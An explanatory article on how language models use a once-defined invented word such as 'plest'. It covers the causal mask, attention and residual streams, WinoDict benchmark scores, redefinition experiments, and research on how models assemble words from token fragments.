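# How a language model learns a word from one definition, and what probes find in each of its layers

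## The question, and the parts of a language model it involves

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts little by little over a very large body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights stay fixed after training, so a prompt does not alter them, but it can still change how the model behaves. Researchers call this change in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, used the term for learning that takes place within a single pass through a text.

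An invented word makes a clean test case because training cannot have taught the model its meaning. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark that includes the invented verb "to plest". The prompt defines the verb as being scared of something or wanting to avoid it, then uses it in a sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they plested violence." Under this definition, "they" refers to the councilmen. If "plest" meant to recommend or support something in public, "they" would refer to the demonstrators. The rest of the sentence is the same in both cases, so a model that reliably gets both right must be using the definition.

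The model's weights don't change when it reads the definition, so the new word's meaning isn't stored in them. Yet by the time the model reaches "plested", something inside it must differ depending on which definition came before. The question is what differs, where in the text and in which part of the model the difference arises, and whether an outside observer can read it.

### From "chromium" to "Gigamuru"

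Psychologists studied a related question in children long before language models existed. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) introduced 19 three-year-olds to the word "chromium", which in their experiment named the colour olive green. A nursery teacher took each child aside and asked for, say, the chromium tray and not the red one, without defining the word. Seven to ten days later, a research assistant tested what the children had learned. Carey and Bartlett estimated that about half had learned something from that one encounter, but the evidence is fairly weak. When the assistant asked for the chromium colour after a single exposure, 8 of the 19 children pointed to olive, but so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word. There is better evidence from a task about which words name colours. Eight children could do the task, and four of them accepted "chromium"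 and rejected the nonsense word "tearval". After two more exposures, which began ten weeks later, only one child had the complete mapping from word to colour. Carey and Bartlett therefore distinguished a "fast mapping", which the first encounters produce and which holds a small fraction of what there is to know about a word, from a slow "extended mapping" that builds on it.

Brown and colleagues cited this work when they tested GPT-3 on invented words, but they gave the model a definition and had it use the word, whereas the children had to infer a meaning from a use. The prompt began with a human-written example for "whatpu", a small furry animal. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more words, each defined once in the prompt. For "Gigamuru", a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about an instrument from an uncle that the speaker loves to play at home. For "screeg", to swing a sword at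 something, it used the plausible past tense "screeghed", though the sentence was slightly awkward. The researchers generated all the examples in one sitting, left none out, and judged the model at least proficient at the task.

This is little evidence. The test had no score and no comparison without the definitions, and the sentence GPT-3 wrote about a "Gigamuru" would fit a board game nearly as well. Eisenschlos and colleagues called the test purely qualitative and built their benchmark to try to improve on it. The word "learning" also tends to hide a difference between GPT-3 and the children. A child who had learned something about "chromium" still knew it a week later, whereas GPT-3 retains what it learned about "Gigamuru" only while the definition is in its prompt.

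Brown and colleagues left open how much of this counts as learning. A model might learn a new task from scratch while it processes the prompt, or it might recognise a task from its training, and they thought nonsense words were one of the likelier cases of learning from scratch. The general skill of applying a definition could easily come from training, which presumably includes many definitions. But the model can't have learned in training that "plest" means fear, so it must hold that pairing somewhere other than in its weights.

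### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are "decoder-only" transformers, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It usually splits an unfamiliar word into several tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers.

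These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (short for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a simple neural network). Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a token position the residual stream, and notes that whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. The hidden state is the value of this sum at one token position after a given layer. A prompt of 30 tokens therefore produces a grid of 30 by 96 hidden states in GPT-3, or 2,880 in all, and the search for the meaning of "plest" is a search through such a grid. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the hidden state at the last position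 after the last layer.

Information crosses from one token position to another only in the attention part. This consists of many attention heads working side by side (96 per layer in GPT-3), and each head copies information from some positions to others. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a formula for what one head adds at position *i* that amounts to this:

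$$
\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,(h_j W_V)\,W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)\cdot(h_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)
$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters the layer at position *i*, the four matrices $W$ are weights set during training, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The query $h_i W_Q$ represents the information relevant to position *i*, and the key $h_j W_K$ represents the information available at position *j*. The head takes the dot product of the query with every available key, which is large where the two match, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value $h_j W_V$ is the content the head copies from position *j*. The head sums the values, weighted by their shares, multiplies the result by $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues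 stress that queries and keys determine where a head copies from, while values and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies.

The matrices are the same for every prompt, but the head computes the shares anew from the hidden states each time. A model with fixed weights can therefore send information along quite different routes in different texts, which explains part of the puzzle.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the MLP as processing every token position independently and in parallel. At each position, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. At "plested", then, an MLP can use information the heads have already copied there, but it cannot copy the definition from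 other positions.

### What the causal mask implies for a defined word

The condition $j\le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. When a definition follows the word it defines, the representation at that word's position therefore can't include any information from the definition.

Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token there. The first layer's attention heads add information from that position and earlier ones, and its MLP adds nothing from other positions, so the resulting hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Each later layer combines these hidden states under the same restriction, so its outputs also depend only on the text up to their position. In a prompt that opens "The verb to plest means", every hidden state at "plest" is therefore the same whether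 the text goes on to speak of fear or of public support. These hidden states can reflect the word's spelling and, from the preceding words, that it is a verb. But at this first appearance of the word they cannot contain the definition that follows, and neither more training nor a larger model would change that as long as the mask is in place.

Brown and colleagues suggested one-way reading as a possible reason why GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, a task that seems to require looking back and comparing. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Leviathan and colleagues gave seven widely used models each prompt twice in a row, so that a model could use the whole first copy when processing each token of the second. With the models told not to reason step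 by step, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none, at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). In one test, which asked for the 25th name in a list and put the question after the list, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit mostly vanished. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because such reasoning often starts by restating the request, which already gives the model a second copy.

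These results fit the argument from the mask, though they measure behaviour and do not show what any hidden state contained. *PARTREP* (2026), which repeats only selected tokens of a prompt, describes each token as gaining a later "echo" that can attend to the whole prompt. A second "plest" placed after the definition would be such an echo, so its hidden states could contain the meaning, while those of the first cannot.

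In an ordinary prompt the next "plest" is the one in the sentence that uses the word. The meaning must therefore be held at positions after the first mention, or looked up from them. Three positions matter most. WinoDict words its definition so that it ends in "avoid an object", which gives:

| Position | Token in the example | Text that its hidden states can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | "plest" | "The verb to plest" |
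| Definition end | "object" | The word and its whole definition |
| Later use | "plested" | The definition, and the new sentence as far as the verb |

When a word spans several tokens, the last token is the one to examine, because the whole word isn't visible from any earlier one. The end of the definition is the first position from which the whole definition is visible, so it is an obvious place for a summary of the meaning to form. But the mask also lets heads at the later use attend directly to "scared" and "avoid". In the councilmen sentence, "they" comes just before "plested", so the mask keeps every hidden state at the pronoun from reflecting the verb, and the model can work out who "they" refers to only from the verb onwards.

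A model's depth sets a second limit. An attention head in layer 40 reads the hidden states that layer 39 produces. If a summary at the end of the definition is complete only after layer 39, a later use of the word cannot receive it before layer 40, and only layer 40 and the layers above it can use it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that passing a state from one token to a later one uses up a layer, so a model cannot do this more times in a row than it has layers left. They studied models writing code and propose that the model repeatedly looks back at the task description in the prompt instead of carrying its current goal forward. Their account shows that a model can seem to carry information forward when it is actually looking it up each time, but whether a defined word works the same way is a separate empirical question.

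### Reading a hidden state and replacing one

Researchers in this field mostly use two tools. The first is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. For example, researchers could write many prompts that define a new word and later use it, with half defining the word as a kind of fear and half as a kind of support. They could then train a probe to tell the two apart from the hidden states at the later use. If the probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, the distinction can be decoded from those hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) and later reviews stress that this does not show that the model uses the distinction.

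Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers save an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt, substitute it for the corresponding vector in a run on another prompt, and see whether the output changes. Suppose they take a vector from a run in which "plest" means to fear and put it into a run in which it means to support. If the answer changes from the demonstrators to the councilmen, the vector carried information about the word's meaning that the model uses.

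The mask provides a check on both tools at the word's first mention, where the hidden states are identical in two prompts that differ only in the definition. Swapping these states between the prompts should change nothing, and a probe for the meaning should do no better than guessing in any layer. If a probe does succeed there, something else in the test prompts predicts the meaning, for instance because certain spellings happened to go with certain meanings.

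### Two senses of what a layer holds

People often ask what a layer "holds" or "knows", which can mean either what its weights store or what can be read from the hidden states it produces. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every prompt. The hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. The meaning of "plest" can be held only in the hidden states. General knowledge about fear, such as that people in charge of a city might well fear violence, has to come from the weights, and it shows up in the hidden states when the text makes it relevant.

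The second sense can also mislead, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the hidden state after layer 60 still contains much of what earlier layers wrote. Finding the meaning there with a probe therefore doesn't show that layer 60 helped produce it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence that the two senses are distinct. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. To locate a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They scrambled the subject's name with random noise so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original internal vectors a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model assert a falsehood, and measured how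 well the edit worked. Edits did not work best in the layers that tracing had identified. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 of a percentage point.

An edit can override a fact from a layer that never stored it, so the success of an edit is also an imperfect guide to where the fact is stored. The result therefore doesn't show that tracing picks out the wrong layers. But it does mean that finding information in the hidden states around layer 15 isn't enough to conclude that the weights of layer 15 store it.

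## What models do with a word defined once

WinoDict measures how reliably models act on a definition like the one for "plest", which is worth knowing before looking for the word's meaning inside a model. Its scores date from 2022 and describe models several generations old. They also need a careful reading, because most of them come from prompts that put the definition after the sentence.

### How WinoDict works

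Eisenschlos and colleagues started from two older benchmarks, the Winograd Schema Challenge and WinoGrande. Both ask which of two people or things a pronoun or a blank refers to, and many of their sentences come in pairs that differ in one key word, such as "feared" and "advocated" in the councilmen sentence. They looked up each key word in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and replaced it with an invented one. The "advocated" version has its own invented verb, "sparn". They made 496 items this way, 180 from Winograd and 316 from WinoGrande. Of the key words, 285 are adjectives and only 123 are verbs, so "plest", a verb, is not typical.

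The researchers invented the words by fitting a simple statistical model to the letter sequences of English words and sampling new strings from it. They threw out any string with a three-letter sequence that no English word contains. They then used a table of common endings to make inflected forms, such as "plested". They ran each language model on five sets of invented words and averaged the results.

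The models didn't have to write an answer. Eisenschlos and colleagues put each of the two candidates in place of the pronoun and compared how probable the model found the text that followed:

$$
\text{score}=\ln P(y\mid x\,o_1)-\ln P(y\mid x\,o_2)
$$

In the running example, $x$ is the sentence as far as "because", $o_1$ is "the city councilmen", $o_2$ is "the demonstrators" and $y$ is "plested violence". A positive score counts as choosing the councilmen. The largest models tested were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. With five worked examples in the prompt, they chose correctly this often (in %):

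| | Winograd, original word | Winograd, invented word | WinoGrande, original word | WinoGrande, invented word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 95.6 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | 91.1 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| People (no worked examples) | 96.5 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 83.3 |

PaLM's score fell by about 17 percentage points on each set when an invented word and its definition replaced the familiar word. Without worked examples, it scored only 65.9% and 60.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The smallest models scored barely above chance.

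People lost accuracy too, about 5 points on one set and 11 on the other, so some of the models' drop comes from the extra work of applying a definition. The human figures are rough, though, because only ten volunteers took part, each judging 15 sentences, and the scores for the original words come from an earlier study with other participants.

### Whether the definition comes first

The paper's printed example puts the definition of "plest" before the sentence. For the scores in the table above, Eisenschlos and colleagues put the definition after the sentence because that worked better. PaLM's accuracy on the Winograd items was 78.6% with the definition after the sentence, 72.2% with it before, and 52.0% with no definition.

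The order changes what the test measures. With the definition $d$ at the end, the model scores the definition along with the rest of the text, and the log-probability for each candidate $o$ splits into two parts:

$$
\ln P(y\,d\mid x\,o)=\ln P(y\mid x\,o)+\ln P(d\mid x\,o\,y)
$$

The first part is the probability of "plested violence" before the model has seen any definition. On its own, it gives about chance accuracy (52.0%), so almost all the accuracy above chance must come from the second part, which measures how well "to be scared of, or want to avoid an object" fits a verb the model has just seen in use. That definition is more likely if the councilmen plested violence than if the demonstrators did.

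In the prompts behind the headline scores, the use comes before the definition, so the model judges the definition against a use it has already read. Because of the causal mask, no hidden state at "plested" can contain the definition, and searching for the meaning there would be pointless. A model could do well on this version without being able to carry a meaning from a definition to a later sentence.

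Therefore, only the scores with the definition first measure how well a model reads a definition and then uses it. In that order, PaLM scored 72.2% on Winograd, 20 points higher than with no definition, and 62.7% on WinoGrande, 11 points higher. This is good evidence that a definition can affect how a model handles a word later in the text, though the effect was far from reliable in PaLM.

Even these scores combine the probabilities of "plested" and "violence". The model computes the probability of "plested" from the hidden state at the end of "the city councilmen", before it processes the verb. Only the probability of "violence" depends on the model's computation at "plested". The test therefore partly measures the probability the model assigns to the new word, which is closer to producing a word than to understanding one.

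Putting a definition before the sentence also evidently lowered PaLM's scores for reasons unrelated to learning a new word, so the six-point gap between the two orders does not measure how much meaning is lost between definition and use. The researchers also tested the original sentences, adding unnecessary definitions of familiar words such as "feared". PaLM's Winograd score fell by about 2 points when the definition came after the sentence and by 10 when it came before.

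### Synonyms, long definitions and familiar words

Eisenschlos and colleagues also tried giving a synonym, in the form "The meaning of plest is similar to fear", and giving new definitions to existing words, which they call "meaning shift". These are PaLM 540B's results with five worked examples, again in %:

| What the prompt gives | Winograd, given first | Winograd, given last | WinoGrande, given first | WinoGrande, given last |
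|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word with definition | 72.2 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
| Invented word with synonym | 74.1 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Familiar word with new definition | 66.1 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| Familiar word with synonym of new meaning | 69.4 | 83.3 | 60.1 | 74.7 |

The paper concludes that synonyms make the task easier, potentially because the model needs only a simple substitution. For invented words, this holds only when the synonym comes last, where the advantage is about 10 points. When it comes first, the synonym is 2 points better than the definition on one set and 2 points worse on the other, and neither difference is clear with a few hundred items. The advantage in the last position is also easy to explain, because a model that scores the word "fear" after "the city councilmen plested violence" is doing nearly the same thing as in the original Winograd task. These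 results therefore don't show that a model can use a new word more easily after reading a synonym than after reading a definition.

Accuracy on the quarter of items with the longest definitions was lower by 12% on Winograd and 5% on WinoGrande, in relative terms. This finding has a similar limit, because the researchers measured it with the definition placed last, where a longer definition also means a longer text to score. Accuracy showed no clear pattern with the word's part of speech, the number of tokens it splits into, how closely it resembles the word it replaced, or how English-looking its spelling is.

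A model might succeed by matching the definition to a word it already knows and treating the new word as a synonym. To test for this, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 more items using meanings that have no single English word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM scored 76.0% on these, about as well as on the main benchmark, so it probably wasn't relying on this shortcut throughout. But with only 20 items, each one changes the score by 5 percentage points.

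### Newer models on similar tests

Nobody seems to have published a WinoDict score for a model from 2025 or 2026. The sentences WinoDict is built from stayed fairly hard for some years after PaLM, even with their original words. *WinoWhat* (2025), which reviews results on the original WinoGrande, lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B, compared with 94% for people. Today's strongest models are much more capable than those two and would very likely beat PaLM's WinoDict scores by a wide margin, but it isn't known how much worse they still do with invented words than with familiar ones.

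Most later tests use real new words. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses terms that dictionaries had recently added, such as "tall relative" for an influential patron. Accuracy fell by over 20% when a model didn't understand the new term in a question. This shows how much not knowing a term lowers accuracy, but not how well a model learns the term from a definition.

The closest evidence on current models comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which tested 21 models on recent Korean coinages. In one task, the model has to say how a word was formed, for instance by blending or abbreviation, first from the word alone and then with its definition. For words that appeared after a model's training data ended, adding the definition raised the average accuracy of the 13 commercial models from 48.5% to 59.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.2% to 78.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 67.3%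 to 82.7%. The gains show that current models use a definition they have just read, although analysing how a word is built is a different task from understanding it in a sentence.

Definitions helped much less with older words, raising average accuracy only from 53.9% to 57.2%. Kim and colleagues think a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. Another possibility is that the definitions gave the models less new information, since they could already define 35% of the older words but only 11% of the newer ones. Kim and colleagues point out that, given definitions, the models did slightly better on the newer words than on the older ones, which redundancy alone wouldn't explain. But the difference is 2 points, and the two sets contain different words.

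### Overriding a meaning the model already has

PaLM scored lower on familiar words with new definitions, and other studies have found that larger models often handle similar redefinitions worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task that redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every family beat chance, but in over half of the families the largest model scored at chance or below. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units of measure new values, and also found that larger models did worse and were more often confident when wrong.

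In early 2026, models still sometimes used a symbol's familiar meaning after being given a new one. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 30 short problems in logic and circuit design, seven of which redefined a symbol or component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro got six of the seven right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. One problem defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of "AB or A′B", where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, this expression is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, which is correct only under the usual meaning. Seven problems are too few to estimate how often models make this mistake.

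An invented word like "plest" mostly avoids this conflict, so it is better than a redefined word like "fear" for studying how a definition takes effect. Redefined words are still useful for studying what happens when a definition conflicts with a meaning the model has already learned.

### How one later sentence can undo a redefinition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) set up such a competition inside the prompt. They formed all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words. For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, to interpret the first word as if it were the second. They then gave it an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability of each word coming next.

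In one example, "letter" is redefined to mean mouse, so the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." should end in "letter". Averaged over all pairs, this single instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. The model's preference did not reverse in this way when the sentence called for the other meaning, so the swap was mostly limited to sentences where it made sense.

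The researchers then put one more sentence between the redefinition and the unfinished one, without telling the model what it was for. It either used a word normally ("The mouse eats crumbs") or put the other word in its place ("The letter eats crumbs"). Without a redefinition, these sentences made little difference. After one, they could make a great deal:

| Redefinition | Sentence that follows | Effect on the completion |
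|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none: the redefinition holds |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | The preference returns from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | The preference switches from "mouse" to "letter", as under the opposite redefinition |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" becomes less likely, with no matching change for "letter" |

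Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence that later text can revise, not as a fixed rule. Because of the causal mask, the hidden states at the redefinition are the same whichever sentence comes next, so whatever reverses the model's answer must happen at later positions, either in the extra sentence or where the model makes its prediction. If a definition of "plest" works similarly, a summary of the meaning at the end of the definition would not fully determine how the model later uses the word.

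The study covers only one model, and its 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words. Some of the shifts might occur because models tend to repeat words they have recently seen. The test also measures which word the model produces, as the WinoDict scores partly do, while the instruction concerns how to interpret a word. The overall pattern persisted when the researchers tried four other wordings on a subset of 56 pairs. One of these told the model to change only how it understood the words, not how it produced them. A model that separated understanding from production should not have swapped the words in that case, so the completions are at best an indirect measure of interpretation.

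### Learning from examples instead of a definition

A reader can also learn a word by seeing it used, as the children who heard about the "chromium" tray did, but an example only narrows down the meaning that a definition would state. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) describes a small test in which sentences used the invented word "zoorplick" to mean a bear, glue or a thief. GPT-4 needed three or four sentences to identify the glue and the thief. It had more trouble with the bear, which it confused with other wild predators, presumably because much of what people write about bears is also true of wolves. GPT-4 had also written the sentences, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

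Newer models have the same limit. In *KoAGE*, commercial models could define 11.1% of words from after their training without an example sentence, and still only 31.2% with one. When they only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 83.3% of the time. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a benchmark of Korean newspaper words, also found substantial gains from usage examples.

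Unlike people, models also seem not to learn from the grammatical patterns a word never appears in. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they extend this to invented adjectives of the same type. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that larger models can interpret an invented word from the grammatical pattern around it, but that even the largest don't learn to avoid using a word in a pattern where they have never seen it.

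The most detailed study of learning from examples is *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method called Minnow. Each training sequence contains five sentences that share a word, with that word replaced by a placeholder token. The model learns to predict the sequence token by token, and to do this well it has to use the earlier sentences to work out what the placeholder could mean. Because the placeholder stands for a different word in each sequence, the weights can't store one meaning for it, and training can only teach the general skill of inferring a meaning from context.

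In the main test, the model saw four sets of example sentences, each for a different hidden word, and had to match a further sentence to the right set. Guessing would give 25%. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about as much text as a child hears in a year. These models scored 72% with child-directed speech and 77% with a more varied collection. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which had trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% without Minnow. Models evidently don't need an enormous amount of text to learn this skill if they are trained on it directly.

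Wang and colleagues also applied Minnow to Llama-3 8B itself, training only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. This raised the model's score on the varied collection from 78% to 87%. A model could partly solve that test by matching topics, so they ran a second test in which it had to distinguish, for example, a new noun from a new verb in unrelated sentences. Accuracy on the second test rose from 64% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

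None of the model's layers changed, so they must already have been able to do more with a new word than the ordinary prompt brought out. Part of the gain may come just from a better stand-in for the word. The comparison prompts used the made-up word "dax", and the researchers note that a model may infer a meaning for such a word from its form. "Plest" could mislead a model in the same way.

A single example can leave part of a word's meaning unclear, as the definitions the model wrote show. It saw "swiz", which means a deception or trick, in a sentence where a collector inspects an antique watch and disappoints the seller by calling it a swiz. The model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which includes being fake but not the intent to deceive. None of these studies teaches the same words once by definition and once by example and then compares the results on one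 task, so they don't show how much more a definition helps.

In the "plest" example, both the definition and the sentence that uses the word give information about its meaning. Even before working out who "they" are, a reader can tell from the councilmen sentence that plesting is something people do with regard to violence and that it can be a reason to refuse a permit. Some of what a probe finds at "plested" could therefore come from that sentence rather than from the definition. Comparing runs that differ only in the definition controls for this.

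## How an unfamiliar word is assembled from fragments

A tokenizer with no token for "plest" might split it into "pl" and "est". Neither fragment has anything to do with fear, and "est" also ends "fastest" and begins "establish". Before the model can associate a definition with the word, it has to distinguish this "est" from the others. It can do so only at the last fragment, because the causal mask prevents earlier fragments from using information from later ones. Researchers call the assembly of fragments into one representation detokenization.

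A language model also has to assemble some ordinary words from fragments. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these fragments means north or east.

### Splitting words the model already knows

The most detailed account comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that have a token of their own and made Llama-2-7B read them in two pieces. The hidden state for "poor" as a single token then shows what a successful assembly of "po" and "or" should look like. They call the similarity between the two states canonicity:

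$$
\text{canonicity}=\cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last fragment}},\;h^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\right)
$$

Here $h^{(30)}$ is the hidden state after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Papers on this topic usually count layers from zero, so "layer 1" below is the model's second layer.

Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction is the same as after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. The successful splits aren't always the ones a person would choose. "Ad" plus "vanced" works, but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

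Busigin and Pinter then built over 12,000 pairs of split words, each with one success and one failure. In about half the pairs, the words share their last fragment, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). In the others they share the first, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). The researchers copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed run. Without this change, the failed run's similarity to the successful run's word averaged 0.43, compared with 0.95 for the successful run. They measured what share of that gap the copied output closed.

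When two words share the fragment "or", any difference between the runs has to reach that position through attention. Copying the layer 1 attention output from the "poor" run into the "err|or" run closed 53% of the gap between them, more than copying any other single component. Three attention heads together accounted for 39%. Their effect came from the content they copied from the first fragment, and hardly at all from where they attended. On a measure used for both, the intervention closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect isn't just what early attention does with any neighbouring token.

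The vectors these three heads write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore brings only some information about "po" to the last position, not the whole word "poor".

When the words share "fo", the attention outputs are nearly identical, and swapping them closes 1% of the gap. Swapping the layer 1 MLP output closes 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first fragment and the MLP combines it with the last one. The swap doesn't fully show that the MLP combines them, because an MLP output copied from "fo|lder" also carries information about "lder" itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. But deleting that MLP's output in successful runs lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so the MLP does contribute.

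### Longer words and other models

With more fragments, the ones in the middle act as relays, passing on information about the first. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowers canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Relaying takes extra layers, though fewer for each further fragment. Busigin and Pinter measured this in twelve models by copying the last fragment's entire hidden state, layer by layer, and noting the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap:

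| How the model encodes word order | Models | Two fragments | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE) | 6 | layers 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. A model with learned absolute positions has a separate vector for each place in the text, and its attention heads must use these vectors to identify the token that came just before. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this step requires the extra layers, but they haven't tested it. Size, depth, tokenizer and training text don't correlate with the split, though twelve models is a small sample for ruling them out.

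All twelve date from 2024 or earlier. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Alibaba's newer Qwen3 and found that models often assemble intermediate pieces before the whole word. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" can be recovered from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the state at "la" in the fifth.

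### The inner lexicon and the fading of fragments

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose that a model has an "inner lexicon", a stock of words larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary. To test whether this lexicon includes a word that the tokenizer splits into fragments, they took the hidden state at the word's last fragment, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked Llama-2-7B to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of words, no layer's state let the model reproduce the word.

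Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to the fragments in this process. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars". It fell for the preceding tokens and even for the current one. Other tokens didn't show this drop. The researchers call it "erasure" and interpret it as a sign that the model is replacing fragments with a word.

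"Erasure" is probably too strong a term, because if Llama-2-7B can spell out a whole word from the state at its last fragment, that state must still determine what the fragments were. More likely, the state now identifies the word, and the model gets the spelling from its weights. A linear probe trained on ordinary text could easily miss information about the fragments in that form.

The fading is also a poor way to detect individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a vocabulary from Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words or names made up 45% of the sequences they recovered for Llama-2-7B, but only 5% for Llama-3-8B.

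### Retrieving a word or composing one

The two accounts differ over what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues draw on a view of MLPs as a memory, in which the first matrix compares the incoming vector with many patterns and each match makes the second matrix add a stored vector. On this view, the MLP uses the assembled fragments as a key to retrieve the word. If the MLP only retrieved stored words, it would have nothing to retrieve for "plest".

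To test this, the researchers split known words in two and deleted the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting random MLP outputs made little difference. Some of this drop was to be expected, because they chose the outputs for their resemblance to the word and then measured resemblance. A second test avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can name a country's capital when the country's name is split in two. The model named the right capital 88% of the time with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after deleting the outputs that resembled the country's name.

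Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, and canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and then declined. They think the lack of a threshold rules out the lookup of a discrete entry. But this test can't settle the matter, because it rescales the output after the MLP has computed it, and adding a growing amount of a retrieved vector would also change the cosine smoothly. A better test would be to vary the signal from attention gradually and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or jumps.

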